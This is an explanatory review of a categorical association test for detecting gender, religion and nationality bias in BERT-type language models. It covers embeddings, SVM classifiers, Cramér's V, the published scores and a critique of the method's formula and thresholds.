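# Detecting Discriminatory Bias Through Categorical Association in Pre-Trained Language Models

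## Language models, word vectors and the two places to look for bias

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned patterns of wording from a large body of text before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Such models are now used in chatbots, search engines, translation tools and software that ranks job applicants. Much of the text comes from the web and contains the stereotypes of the people who wrote it. Dusi, Arici and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination Bias Detection Through Categorical Association in Pre-Trained Language Models*, proposed looking for these stereotypes inside the model instead of in its answers. Their categorical association test trains a small classifier on the model's internal representations of words for, say, men and women, applies it to words for jobs, and measures how closely the results match a stereotype.

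### From text to vectors

A neural network works on numbers, so software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokens in English are whole words, but they tend to be smaller in other languages. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

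Each token has its own row in a large table that the model learned during training. That row, a list of numbers, is the token's starting embedding. At this stage "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. The layers of the network then change them. In each layer a mechanism called self-attention replaces every token's vector with a weighted mix:

new vector for token t = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

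Each v is a transformed copy of one token's current vector. The weights α add up to 1, and each depends on how well that token matches token t on features the model learned in training. Dusi's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Analysis and Detection of Social Biases in Deep Neural Language Models*, illustrates this with the sentence "The animal did not cross the street because it was too tired". When the layer computes the new vector for "it", "animal" gets a larger weight than "street". A small network then transforms the result, and the next layer repeats the procedure with its own weights.

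Much of the research on bias has used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Its original English version has 12 such layers and represents each token by 768 numbers. The last layer produces a contextual embedding, which is a vector for one word in one sentence. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a plot of BERT's vectors for "die" in many English and German sentences, where the points form separate clusters for the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article.

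The numbers have something to do with meaning because of a regularity that linguists described in the 1950s, the distributional hypothesis. Words that turn up in similar surroundings tend to mean similar things. The simplest embedding is just a count of a word's neighbours, and Jurafsky and Martin give some real counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
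| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 | 13 |

The usual measure of similarity between two such rows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For rows of counts, it ranges from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same proportions throughout). On these four columns alone, "cherry" has a cosine of about 0.97 with "strawberry" and about 0.02 with "digital", although nobody entered the fact that cherries are fruit.

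Modern models predict words instead of counting them. During pre-training, a program compares the model's prediction for a word with the actual word, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right word more likely next time. Words that fit the same contexts end up with similar vectors. The same training also teaches the model social habits reflected in the text. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is the unfinished sentence "The professor said that". A model trained on text where "he" repeatedly comes next might learn to associate professors only with men.

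### Encoders and generators

BERT is an encoder. During training, a program selects 15% of the tokens in a passage and blanks out most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. Developers put a classifier on top of an encoder and train it on labelled examples to do tasks such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. They don't normally use encoders to write text.

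GPT models generate text by predicting the next token from the earlier ones only, appending it to the text, and predicting again. Like BERT, they have contextual embeddings, but a token's embedding can't draw on later tokens, which matters when measuring bias. In "The nurse said she was tired", BERT's vector for "nurse" can draw on "she", but a GPT model's can't because "she" comes later.

Another difficulty is that the public can read the vectors of open-weight models but can see only the replies of closed ones. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, give this as one reason that methods requiring a model's vectors are increasingly hard to apply to large modern systems. Chatbots also go through several rounds of training after pre-training, to follow instructions, match human preferences and solve problems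 with checkable answers, so a pre-trained model's vectors are only indirectly related to the replies a chatbot's user reads.

### Gender in the geometry

Research on bias in word vectors goes back largely to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). They used word2vec embeddings trained on Google News. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction in the space, and every occupation lies somewhere along it. They found homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege at the "he" end.

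They then asked ten American crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ratings and the positions had a rank correlation of 0.51, so the geometry followed common stereotypes, though fairly loosely. Positions in a second set of vectors, made by a different algorithm from web pages, had a correlation of 0.81 with the first, so the result is unlikely to come from one newspaper archive alone.

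The analogy in the title became the best-known part. A program searched the vectors for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" differ, and found 150. At least five of ten raters judged 29 of these pairs to be stereotyped, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon, and 72 to be appropriate, such as queen and king. The analogies are weaker evidence than the occupations. Dusi cites later critics who showed that the results depend on subjective choices in the set-up. Jurafsky and Martin point out that, in the usual analogy method, the word nearest to the computed answer is usually one of the words in the question or a variant of it, so the program has to exclude those.

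Word vectors can capture associations that counts of word pairs miss, as an example in the 2016 paper shows. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse" because writers mention gender when they find it unusual. A simple count of word pairs would therefore associate nursing with men. But the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female", because it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears, not only the adjective before it.

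### A dividing surface

Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted words by gender in a way that resembles the later test. Crowd workers suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", or by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions of each kind, and classed a word as female if its vector lay closer to "she" than to "he". This rule matched the crowd's label for 92% of the definitional words and almost as many, 89%, of the stereotyped ones. Because the test used only the most frequent suggestions, these figures describe clear cases.

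That rule is a simple linear classifier. In general, a linear classifier takes a point x with coordinates x₁ to x_d and computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The classifier assigns a point to one group if its score is positive and to the other if it is negative. In the pronoun rule, with all vectors scaled to the same length, the weights w are the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he", and b is zero. The points that score zero form the dividing surface, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat surface in BERT's 768. Normally a training program chooses w and b from labelled examples so that as many examples as possible fall on the correct side.

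The surface puts every point in the space on one side or the other, including points for which the labels make no sense. A classifier trained on words for men and women will assign "firefighter" to one of the two groups, and it would do the same with "teapot". One word's placement therefore means little. Placement is more informative when a whole class of words falls mostly on one side and a contrasting class falls mostly on the other.

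Dusi uses two terms to describe such cases. A protected property is an attribute that defines the groups at risk, such as gender. A stereotyped property is an attribute where prejudice may appear, such as profession. Each property has a few classes, and ordinary words represent them. For example, "he", "father" and "brother" stand for male, and "she", "mother" and "sister" stand for female. Professions might be divided into those held mostly by women and those held mostly by men. Neither property is objectionable alone, and the mathematics does not distinguish the protected property from the stereotyped one. Dusi considers a model biased when its representations of the two properties are associated in a way that reflects a stereotype.

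Under this broad definition, the ideal model has no systematic association between gender and profession, although the two are associated in the world and text about nurses partly reflects who nurses are. Dusi accepts that stereotypes may encode real statistical patterns, which they oversimplify and exaggerate. There is some evidence that word vectors exaggerate these patterns too. Jurafsky and Martin cite work that found stronger biases in embeddings than in actual employment figures. Still, an association alone doesn't show how much of it comes from prejudice and how much from real differences in employment.

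### Inside the model or in its use

A researcher can look for bias inside a language model or in its output on a task. Internal, or intrinsic, measures are scores taken from the model's vectors or word probabilities, apart from any application. They include the categorical association test and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words lie to two sets of attributes. Downstream, or extrinsic, bias is unequal treatment of groups in what a model writes, classifies or decides when it is used for a task. In *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings*, Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025) name image generation, machine translation and the ranking of CVs as applications in which social stereotypes appear. To check a CV ranker, a researcher could submit equally qualified men and women and compare their places on the list.

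A developer can use an internal measure before the model has an application, and it may show where an association is located. A downstream measure gets closer to what happens to people, but it covers only the tasks and data that someone chose to test, and the cause of an unfair result can be hard to trace.

Jurafsky and Martin distinguish two kinds of harm. A system causes allocational harm (other writers say allocative) when it distributes resources such as jobs or credit unfairly between groups, and representational harm when it demeans or ignores a group. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models*, a survey by Anoop K, Gangan and colleagues (2022), includes an example of representational harm in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was given the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" and continued with an armed attack on a synagogue, portraying Muslims as killers.

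Researchers use the term "representational harm" differently. Jurafsky and Martin apply it when vectors place African-American names near unpleasant words, whereas Pan, Raj and Zhu, in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, apply it to distorted portrayals in generated text. The second usage separates a possible cause, the associations in the vectors, from its effect, the way text portrays people.

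### Association and discrimination

In ordinary speech, discriminating against people means treating them worse because of the group they belong to. Legal definitions vary by country, but many distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of sex, religion or another protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Computer scientists make a similar distinction. Following earlier work on fair classifiers, Bolukbasi and colleagues call discrimination direct when a rule uses gender or race itself, and indirect when it uses correlates of gender or race that lead to disproportionate treatment, intended or not.

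All of these definitions require a person who is affected. Word vectors contain "no clear individuals", as Bolukbasi and colleagues put it, and no decisions either. They give a hypothetical example of harm in which a search engine uses word vectors to rank the web pages of computer science students at one university. Two pages are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. Because "John" lies closer to computing terms, the search engine ranks John's page higher, and an employer who reads from the top finds John first. Mary would be treated worse, but only once a search engine, a query, two comparable people and a ranking are involved. A score for gender and profession includes none of these, so it cannot amount to a finding of discrimination, however large it is.

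The categorical association test, like any internal measure, could still serve as a warning if associations inside a model reliably predict biased outputs. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Dusi points out that a model with biased vectors may make fair predictions because of what happens later in the system, and that a model with fairly balanced vectors may pick up unfairness while it learns a task. Abramski and colleagues report that internal and downstream scores did not always correlate in recent comparisons. If strong associations did regularly precede unequal treatment, developers could screen a model before anyone built a hiring tool on it. Otherwise, they might repair the vectors while the unfair decisions came from somewhere else.

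## How the categorical association test works

The categorical association test trains a classifier to tell protected groups apart, then uses it to sort words for jobs or character traits into those groups. If the model's vectors contain no link between gender and profession, the classifier should classify about the same share of "women's jobs" and "men's jobs" as female. The final score measures how far the results depart from equal shares.

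### Word lists and sentences

Dusi and colleagues took their words from online dictionaries, websites for learners of English and earlier research. For gender they used 51 male and 51 female words, including pronouns, family terms, titles and adjectives like "manly". Most of these form pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "monk" and "nun". The religion lists, with 20 Christian words and 17 Muslim ones, match less well. The Muslim list includes "sultan" and "emir", but the Christian list has no secular rulers, so a classifier trained on these lists could partly learn to recognise words for rulers instead of Muslim words.

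The main source for professions was WinoGender, a dataset of 60 occupations with the percentage of women working in each. Dusi's thesis calls the 30 occupations with the highest percentages "female-leaning" and the other 30 "male-leaning". These labels are based on rank, so women need not be a majority in every female-leaning job. The researchers also used about 470 jobs split by salary, 240 character adjectives (half of them flattering), and verbs such as "donate" and "steal".

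Five of the 470 words on the salary list ("actor", "priest", "monk", "nun" and "waiter") are also on the gender lists, so the classifier was given the right answers for them in training. This small flaw can't change the score much.

BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, so the next step is to put every word into sentences. Each word is labeled with its grammatical role, and each template is a sentence with a gap that accepts only certain roles. "He" fits "___ has a lot of friends", "him" fits "You should meet ___", and "father" fits "The ___ looked at me". A program changes "a" to "an" where necessary. Every role has at least three templates, and common words fit ten on average.

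The test puts every job into the same templates, such as "It's not easy to be ___". If "nurse" appeared only in sentences about hospitals and "engineer" only in sentences about bridges, any difference between their vectors might come from the sentences rather than the jobs. The paper lists eleven templates for jobs, and none contains "he" or "she". This is a sensible precaution because a pronoun anywhere in the sentence could affect BERT's vector for the job. Some of the templates are rather loaded ("If you fail, you'll end up being ___"), but every job gets the same wording. Dusi and colleagues accept that template sentences don't exactly replicate real-world text.

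### One vector per word

A program feeds each sentence to the model separately and keeps only the last layer's vectors for the tokens of the word under study. Each vector has 768 numbers in all four models that Dusi and colleagues tested (BERT and three related models).

The program then averages vectors in two rounds. A job title such as "air traffic controller" has several tokens, so the program averages their vectors entry by entry. The researchers also tried dropping all words with more than one token and, separately, using only the first token, which would have represented "air traffic controller" by the vector for "air". They found that averaging worked best, though they give no figures for the comparison.

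The second average is over sentences. If a word w appears in k sentences, its final vector is

E(w) = (E(w, s₁) + E(w, s₂) + … + E(w, s_k)) / k

where E(w, s₁) is its vector in the first sentence, and so on. If the first entry for "nurse" were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three sentences, the first entry of the final vector would be 0.5.

Averaging limits the influence of any one odd sentence. It also loses much of what distinguishes BERT from word2vec, because every word ends up with a single fixed vector. If a model linked nursing with women in hospital dramas but not in job adverts, the test could at best measure a blend of the two, and its templates include neither kind of text.

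### Training the classifier

The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM) with a constant and one weight for each of the 768 numbers. Training finds these values using only protected words.

With 102 gendered words in a space of 768 dimensions, many flat surfaces separate the male words from the female ones without error. An SVM picks the surface with the widest gap between it and the nearest words on either side. In two dimensions, the surface would be a line between two clusters of dots, drawn as far as possible from both.

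Dusi, Arici and colleagues (2022) used a common version of the SVM in an earlier study, *Graphical Identification of Gender Bias in BERT with a Weakly Supervised Approach*. It finds the weights that minimise

½(w₁² + … + w₇₆₈²) + C × sum over all training words of max(0, 1 − y × score)²

Here y is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male word, and the score is the word's weighted sum, including the constant term. The first part keeps the weights small, which makes the gap wide. The second part adds a penalty for each word that lies inside the gap or on the wrong side of the surface. C sets how much these penalties count.

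Some comparisons involve three or four groups, such as Christian, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist. The usual solution is to train one surface per group to separate that group from all the others, then assign each word to the group with the highest score.

Dusi and colleagues also tried four other kinds of classifier. Decision trees divide the words by one entry at a time, and random forests combine many such trees. The third was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The fourth was linear discriminant analysis, which draws a flat surface like the SVM but calculates it from the average and spread of each group. The SVM performed best, and they attribute the others' weaker results to a shortage of training words. This explanation makes sense for discriminant analysis, because the standard method has to estimate how every pair of entries varies together. That requires almost 300,000 numbers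 from about 100 words, compared with 769 for the SVM.

In the thesis, Dusi gives two further reasons for using a flat surface. Earlier research suggests that models encode at least some biases along straight directions in the space, which a flat surface is suited to finding. The weights are also easy to interpret, since an entry with a large weight, positive or negative, generally has more influence on the sorting.

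Neither the paper nor the thesis defines "best" in this comparison. It could mean the classifier that most accurately recognised gendered words it had not seen before, or the one that found the strongest associations. Choosing the classifier with the strongest associations would push the bias scores up.

Dusi and colleagues then apply the classifier to the stereotyped words without the usual test on gendered words held back from training. A low score could therefore mean either that the vectors contain no association or that the classifier learned gender badly.

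### Counting and scoring

The trained classifier now sorts the jobs. Each job ends up with two labels, one from the word list (female-leaning or male-leaning) and one from the classifier (female or male). Counting the combinations gives a contingency table. This is the one for BERT in Dusi's thesis, with totals added:

| | Sorted as female | Sorted as male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female-leaning jobs | 16.6 | 13.4 | 30 |
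| Male-leaning jobs | 7.1 | 22.9 | 30 |
| Total | 23.7 | 36.3 | 60 |

The counts are fractions because they are averages over 100 runs, each using a random 95% of the words and 80% of the templates. On average, the classifier put 55% of the female-leaning jobs on the female side, compared with 24% of the male-leaning ones.

Cramér's V turns such a table into one number. The first step is to work out how many words each cell would contain if the two labels had nothing to do with each other:

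E = row total × column total / n

where n is the total number of words. The second step compares these expected counts with the observed counts, O:

χ² = sum over all cells of (O − E)² / E

This is the chi-squared statistic, which is 0 when every cell is exactly as expected. The last step puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

V = √( χ² / (n × m) )

Here m is one less than the number of rows or the number of columns, whichever is smaller. For a table with two rows and two columns, m is 1.

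In the BERT table, the expected number of female-leaning jobs on the female side is 30 × 23.7 / 60 = 11.85. The expected number on the male side is 30 × 36.3 / 60 = 18.15. The second row has the same expected counts because it also contains 30 jobs. Every cell differs from its expected count by 4.75, so

χ² = 2 × 4.75² / 11.85 + 2 × 4.75² / 18.15 = 3.81 + 2.49 ≈ 6.29

V = √(6.29 / 60) ≈ 0.324

Dusi reports the same figure as 32.39%. The percentage sign is a little misleading because V isn't a proportion. About 66% of the jobs fell on the side that the stereotype predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If all 30 female-leaning jobs were on the female side and all 30 male-leaning jobs were on the male side, V would be 1.

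The formula that Dusi and colleagues print does not give this result. They define the observed and expected frequencies as proportions, so 16.6 becomes 16.6/60, or about 0.277, but they still divide by n under the square root. Using proportions already divides chi-squared by n, so the printed formula does it twice, and V for BERT comes out at 0.04. No table of 60 words could score above 0.13, even with a perfect stereotype, so anyone who programmed the test from the printed formula would find hardly any bias in any model. The thesis repeats the formula. The error seems to be only in the write-up, because the version with counts reproduces the published scores for this comparison in all four models.

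The formula reproduces the scores to the last printed digit from counts with one decimal place, which suggests that the researchers averaged the tables and then computed V once. Averaging 100 separate values of V would normally give a slightly higher figure, because V can't be negative and chance deviations in opposite directions therefore don't cancel out.

### Why Cramér's V

Chi-squared alone is hard to compare across word lists because it grows with the number of words. If the BERT table had 120 jobs sorted in the same proportions, chi-squared would double to 12.59, and V would stay at 0.324.

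An earlier version of the test used chi-squared. Dusi, Gerevini and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Bias Detection in Transformers-based Language Models*, converted it into a p-value, which is the probability of getting a table at least as lopsided as the observed one if the two properties were unrelated. For religion and adjectives they got 0.00000011 and, in a common misreading of p-values, concluded that the properties were correlated with a probability above 0.999999. A p-value also doesn't measure the strength of an association, since even a very weak one will produce a tiny p-value if there are enough words.

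The second candidate, the phi coefficient, runs from −1 to 1. Dusi and colleagues rejected it because it requires the same number of classes on both sides, and they wanted to compare, for example, four religions with two kinds of adjective. But six of their ten comparisons have two classes on each side. In those cases V is phi without its sign, so phi would have given the same magnitudes and also shown the direction of the association.

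Tschuprow's T, the third candidate, works for tables of any shape. It is the same as V except that it replaces m with the square root of (rows − 1) × (columns − 1). But T can reach 1 only in square tables. With two kinds of adjective and four religions, its highest possible value is about 0.76. V can reach 1 in a table of any shape, so Dusi and colleagues chose it.

One weakness of V is that chance alone usually produces a score above zero. If a classifier sorted 60 jobs by coin toss, the two rows would rarely be identical, and V would average about 0.10. *A bias-correction for Cramér's V and Tschuprow's T* (Bergsma, 2013) proposes a correction that subtracts the part of the score expected from chance. This lowers V for the BERT table from 0.32 to about 0.30. In Bergsma's simulations, the correction made little difference to accuracy for two-by-two tables and helped most with large tables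 and small samples.

The number of classes also affects V. With 240 adjectives, random sorting gives an average V of about 0.05 for two religions and about 0.10 for four. A somewhat higher score for the four-religion comparison is therefore not evidence of a stronger stereotype.

Dusi and colleagues suggest treating a V of 0.2 or more as a possible sign of bias, because biases already known from earlier research scored above that level. But how strong the evidence is at a given V depends on the number of words. For a single two-by-two table to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, V must be at least about 0.25 with 60 words, but only about 0.13 with 240. Even these figures are too low, because they assume that the words are independent, and words like "surgeon" and "brain surgeon" obviously have related vectors.

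### Direction and single words

The score, V, has no sign, so it can't distinguish a stereotype from its reverse. If the two rows of numbers in the BERT table were swapped, the table would describe a model that associates female-leaning jobs with men and male-leaning jobs with women, but V would still be 0.324.

The direction is especially important when one of the classes is unflattering. In *Detecting Stereotyped Representations of Words within Language Models Embedding Space* (2024), a short account of the method, Dusi gives a table for religion and adjectives:

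| | Sorted as Christian | Sorted as Muslim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive adjectives | 59.2 | 60.8 | 120 |
| Negative adjectives | 46 | 74 | 120 |

V for these counts is about 0.11. The classifier split the positive adjectives almost evenly but assigned 62% of the negative ones to Muslims. Swapping the column headings would leave V unchanged, but Christians would then have more of the negative adjectives. To find out which group an association disfavours, a reader has to compare the observed and expected counts in each cell. Here the classifier assigned 74 negative adjectives to Muslims, compared with an expected 67.4.

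V also doesn't measure a general lean towards one group. Dusi writes that, without bias, the classifier should sort the words at random, but V is 0 whenever both rows have the same proportions. Suppose a model's vectors made nearly every job look male, and the classifier put 27 of the 30 female-leaning jobs and 27 of the 30 male-leaning jobs on the male side. V would be 0, although a model that associates work in general with men is arguably biased. The lean would show only in the column totals. It may be reasonable to ignore it, because it may come from the templates or from where training put the classifier's surface.

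Dusi and colleagues describe being able to inspect single words as an advantage over methods that give only an overall score. The simplest way to do this is to list the words in each cell and see, for instance, which female-leaning jobs the classifier labelled male. The classifier's raw scores give more detail. If "nurse" scored +1.8 and "clerk" scored +0.1, both would count equally as female, but "clerk" would be so close to the boundary that a slightly different set of training words might move it across. Running the test many times and counting how often each job falls on the female side would show which placements are stable. Since the classifier has to assign every word to one side, a job that keeps changing sides is probably best treated as unclassified.

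### The visual method of 2022

The test grew out of a method for visualizing bias. Dusi and colleagues wanted a chart of BERT's vectors that someone without technical training could understand at a glance, with stereotypically male jobs in one area and stereotypically female jobs in another. The standard tool for this, principal component analysis, draws a flat chart whose axes are the two directions in which the points vary most. But the biggest differences between job titles may be unrelated to gender.

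Their solution was to discard most of each vector before drawing the chart. They trained a linear SVM on 102 gendered words, ranked the 768 entries by the absolute value of their weights, and kept only the top n. They then ran principal component analysis on the shortened vectors of the gendered words and plotted the shortened vectors of 1,678 job titles on the two resulting axes. In this version, BERT received each word without a surrounding sentence.

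To check the chart, they compared it with another measure of bias. They gave BERT sentences such as "___ is a nurse" and subtracted the probability that it assigned to "he" from the probability that it assigned to "she". If the horizontal axis of the chart really represents gender, a job's position along it should correlate with this prediction score. The correlation depended heavily on n:

| Entries kept (n) | 2 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 768 |
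|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the prediction score, ignoring sign | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The method is the same as ordinary principal component analysis when it uses all 768 entries. When it uses 50, "nurse" and "hostess" appear on the left of the chart and "priest" and "infantryman" appear on the right.

Seven of the ten jobs with the most extreme prediction scores are words like "policewoman", "busgirl", "hostess" and "chairman", whose form indicates a gender. A good model should place these words on different sides, so some of the correlation of 0.42 probably reflects ordinary vocabulary and not stereotypes. The second check is better in this respect because it used the 60 WinoGender occupations, which include "nurse", "engineer" and "hairdresser". The correlation between their positions and the actual percentage of women in each job was 0.56, compared with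 0.24 for the better of the two axes from ordinary principal component analysis and 0.59 for the prediction score.

The free choice of n was a problem, though, because the method had no rule for setting it. The obvious approach is to try several values and keep the one that agrees best with some other measure, but that agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the method works.

The 2023 version kept n but replaced the chart with a table. After shortening the vectors, Dusi and colleagues trained a second classifier on the protected words and used it to sort the stereotyped words. They calculated p-values for values of n from 2 to 768 and highlighted results at n = 235 for religion and adjectives, 42 for gender and salary, and 10 for ethnicity and words about crime. No single value suited all three pairs, and they wrote that choosing n in advance would need further research. Trying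 many settings and reporting a favourable one also makes an association look stronger than it is. For BERT at n = 235, the classifier put 80 of 120 positive adjectives on the Christian side and 81 of 120 negative ones on the Muslim side. This gives a V of about 0.34, compared with 0.14 for BERT on the same pair in the final test. Other changes between the versions may account for part of the gap.

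The 2024 test uses all 768 entries and a single classifier, which avoids the problem of choosing n. The vectors therefore still contain entries unrelated to gender or religion, and the classifier has to learn to give these little weight from only about 100 words, or fewer for religion.

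## What the test found in BERT-type models and how stable the scores are

Dusi and colleagues ran the categorical association test on BERT and three related models. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT's outputs. RoBERTa has BERT's design but was trained longer on more text. ELECTRA was instead trained to pick out the words in a passage that a small network had replaced. All four were trained mainly on English text. Earlier studies had reported stereotypes in each of them, so the experiment was partly a check that the new test could find what other methods had found.

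### Scores for four models

The scores below come from Dusi's thesis, converted from percentages to a 0-to-1 scale. Each summarises 100 runs with randomly selected words and templates. The last column, which is not from the thesis, gives the V that a single table of that size would need to be statistically significant at the 5% level if the words were independent of each other.

| Protected and stereotyped words | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA | 5% line |
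|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 60 jobs split 30/30 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Gender, 60 jobs split 11/49 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Gender, 60 jobs split 20/20/20 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Gender, 473 jobs by salary | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Two nationalities, 240 adjectives | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Two nationalities, 84 verbs | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
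| Three nationalities, 240 adjectives | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Two religions, 240 adjectives | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Three religions, 240 adjectives | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Four religions, 240 adjectives | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The link between gender and profession is the clearest result and appears in all four models. The results for religion and nationality vary much more by model. RoBERTa has the highest score in two of the three comparisons between gender and women's share of a job, but the lowest score in most of the other comparisons. Calling one of these models "more biased" than another without naming the stereotype would therefore be misleading.

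ELECTRA's score of 0.34 for Christians and Muslims is the largest of the two-religion results. If the classifier had divided the adjectives evenly overall, this score would mean it placed about 67% of one kind of adjective on the Muslim side and 33% of the other. Dusi describes the result as a strong association between Muslims and negative adjectives, but gives no table for ELECTRA to confirm the direction. For three or four religions, the score alone doesn't show which religion is involved, so the 0.42 could come largely from the Jewish words.

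The salary result has the same problem. The researchers wanted to test whether the models associate men with better-paid jobs, but without the table, a score of 0.13 is only evidence of some association.

The nationality scores are mostly low. In the text of their 2024 paper, Dusi and colleagues misprint two of RoBERTa's nationality scores as 0.036% and 0.047%. The correct values are 3.6% and 4.7%.

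### The overall lean towards men

Dusi prints the full gender tables for the 30/30 split, which show what the classifier did in each model. The last column below is again a separate calculation.

| | Female-leaning jobs sorted as female (of 30) | Male-leaning jobs sorted as female (of 30) | V | Highest possible V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16.6 | 7.1 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| DistilBERT | 9.3 | 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
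| RoBERTa | 18.1 | 5.8 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| ELECTRA | 11.6 | 3.9 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

In every model, the classifier labelled more female-leaning than male-leaning jobs as female, as the stereotype predicts. It labelled most of the female-leaning jobs as female only in BERT and RoBERTa, although Dusi writes more broadly that it labels jobs with more women as female. In DistilBERT, it labelled about 21 of the 30 female-leaning jobs as male, and in ELECTRA about 18.

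This lean towards men also limits how high V can go. DistilBERT's classifier put only 14.1 of the 60 jobs on the female side. Even if all of them had been female-leaning jobs, V would have been 0.55, not 1. RoBERTa's classifier divided the jobs more evenly, so its V could have reached 0.81.

Dividing each score by its own maximum gives 0.51 for RoBERTa, 0.50 for ELECTRA, 0.40 for BERT and 0.32 for DistilBERT, so RoBERTa's lead over ELECTRA almost disappears. This ratio isn't clearly a better measure, because it corrects for the lean towards men, which might itself be a bias. Still, a difference of 0.13 between two models may depend more on where the classifier's boundary fell than on how strongly each model associates particular jobs with women.

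### The same jobs with a different dividing line

DistilBERT's score doubles, from 0.18 to 0.36, when the same 60 jobs are regrouped so that the female-leaning group has 11 jobs instead of 30. BERT drops from second place among the four models to last, although its score hardly changes.

The published figures are enough for a rough reconstruction of what happened. For a table with two rows and two columns,

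V = (n × a − R × C) / √( R × (n − R) × C × (n − C) )

where n is the number of jobs, R is the number of female-leaning jobs, C is the number sorted as female, and a is the number that are both. (The formula gives V when the association follows the stereotype.) In DistilBERT, C is 14.1. If the classifier sorted the jobs in the same way in both experiments, a V of 0.36 with R = 11 requires a to be about 6.1. So about six of the 11 jobs with the most women were on the female side. Since 9.3 of the top 30 were there, only about three of the next 19 were.

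Repeating the calculation for the other models gives these estimates of the share of jobs sorted as female:

| | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 jobs with the highest share of women | 75% | 56% | 81% | 64% |
| Next 19 jobs | 44% | 17% | 48% | 24% |
| 30 jobs with the lowest share of women | 24% | 16% | 19% | 13% |

In DistilBERT, nearly all of the association comes from the 11 jobs at the top of the list. The next 19 are no more likely to be on the female side than the 30 male-leaning ones, so including them in the female-leaning group lowers the score. In BERT and RoBERTa, the association extends further down the list.

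The doubling is therefore more than noise, but it shows how much the score depends on the arbitrary choice of where to split the jobs. A researcher who tried only the 30/30 split would have put DistilBERT below the suggested threshold of 0.2 and might have called it unbiased, while the 11/49 split alone would have made it look slightly more biased than BERT. A measure that used each job's percentage of women directly, such as a correlation with the classifier's raw score, would not need a dividing line.

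The religion scores also vary with the number of religions tested. DistilBERT scores 0.12 with two religions, 0.05 with three and 0.21 with four, while RoBERTa scores 0.03, 0.18 and 0.06. Each added religion changes the classifier's boundaries, so some variation is normal. But whether RoBERTa appears to link religion with character depends on whether the test includes 14 Jewish words.

### What counts as a high score

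In the 2024 paper, Dusi and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.2 as a hypothesis and warned that the right value might depend on the number and choice of words. They also wrote that, in their experience, scores below 15 to 20% were not significant. In the thesis, Dusi claims more firmly that scores below 20% "are not statistically significant". Neither publication gives a significance test for these scores.

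A fixed threshold can't do this job, because significance depends on the number of words. For a two-by-two table, chi-squared has to exceed 3.84, which is 1.96 squared. Since V is the square root of chi-squared divided by n, the 5% line is

V = 1.96 / √n

This gives the figures for two-by-two tables in the last column above, such as 0.09 for the 473 jobs on the salary list. Larger tables have higher thresholds because they need a higher chi-squared (5.99 for two rows and three columns, 7.81 for two rows and four columns).

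By this standard, 24 of the 40 scores are significant, compared with 18 that exceed 0.2. The 0.2 rule excludes the other six, including three of the four salary scores, although these weak associations are significant. If none of the associations were real, about two of the 40 scores would still be significant by chance on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the whole set.

The 0.2 threshold is also somewhat circular. The researchers derived it from the scores of known stereotypes in their own experiments, so those experiments can't independently show that a score above 0.2 indicates bias.

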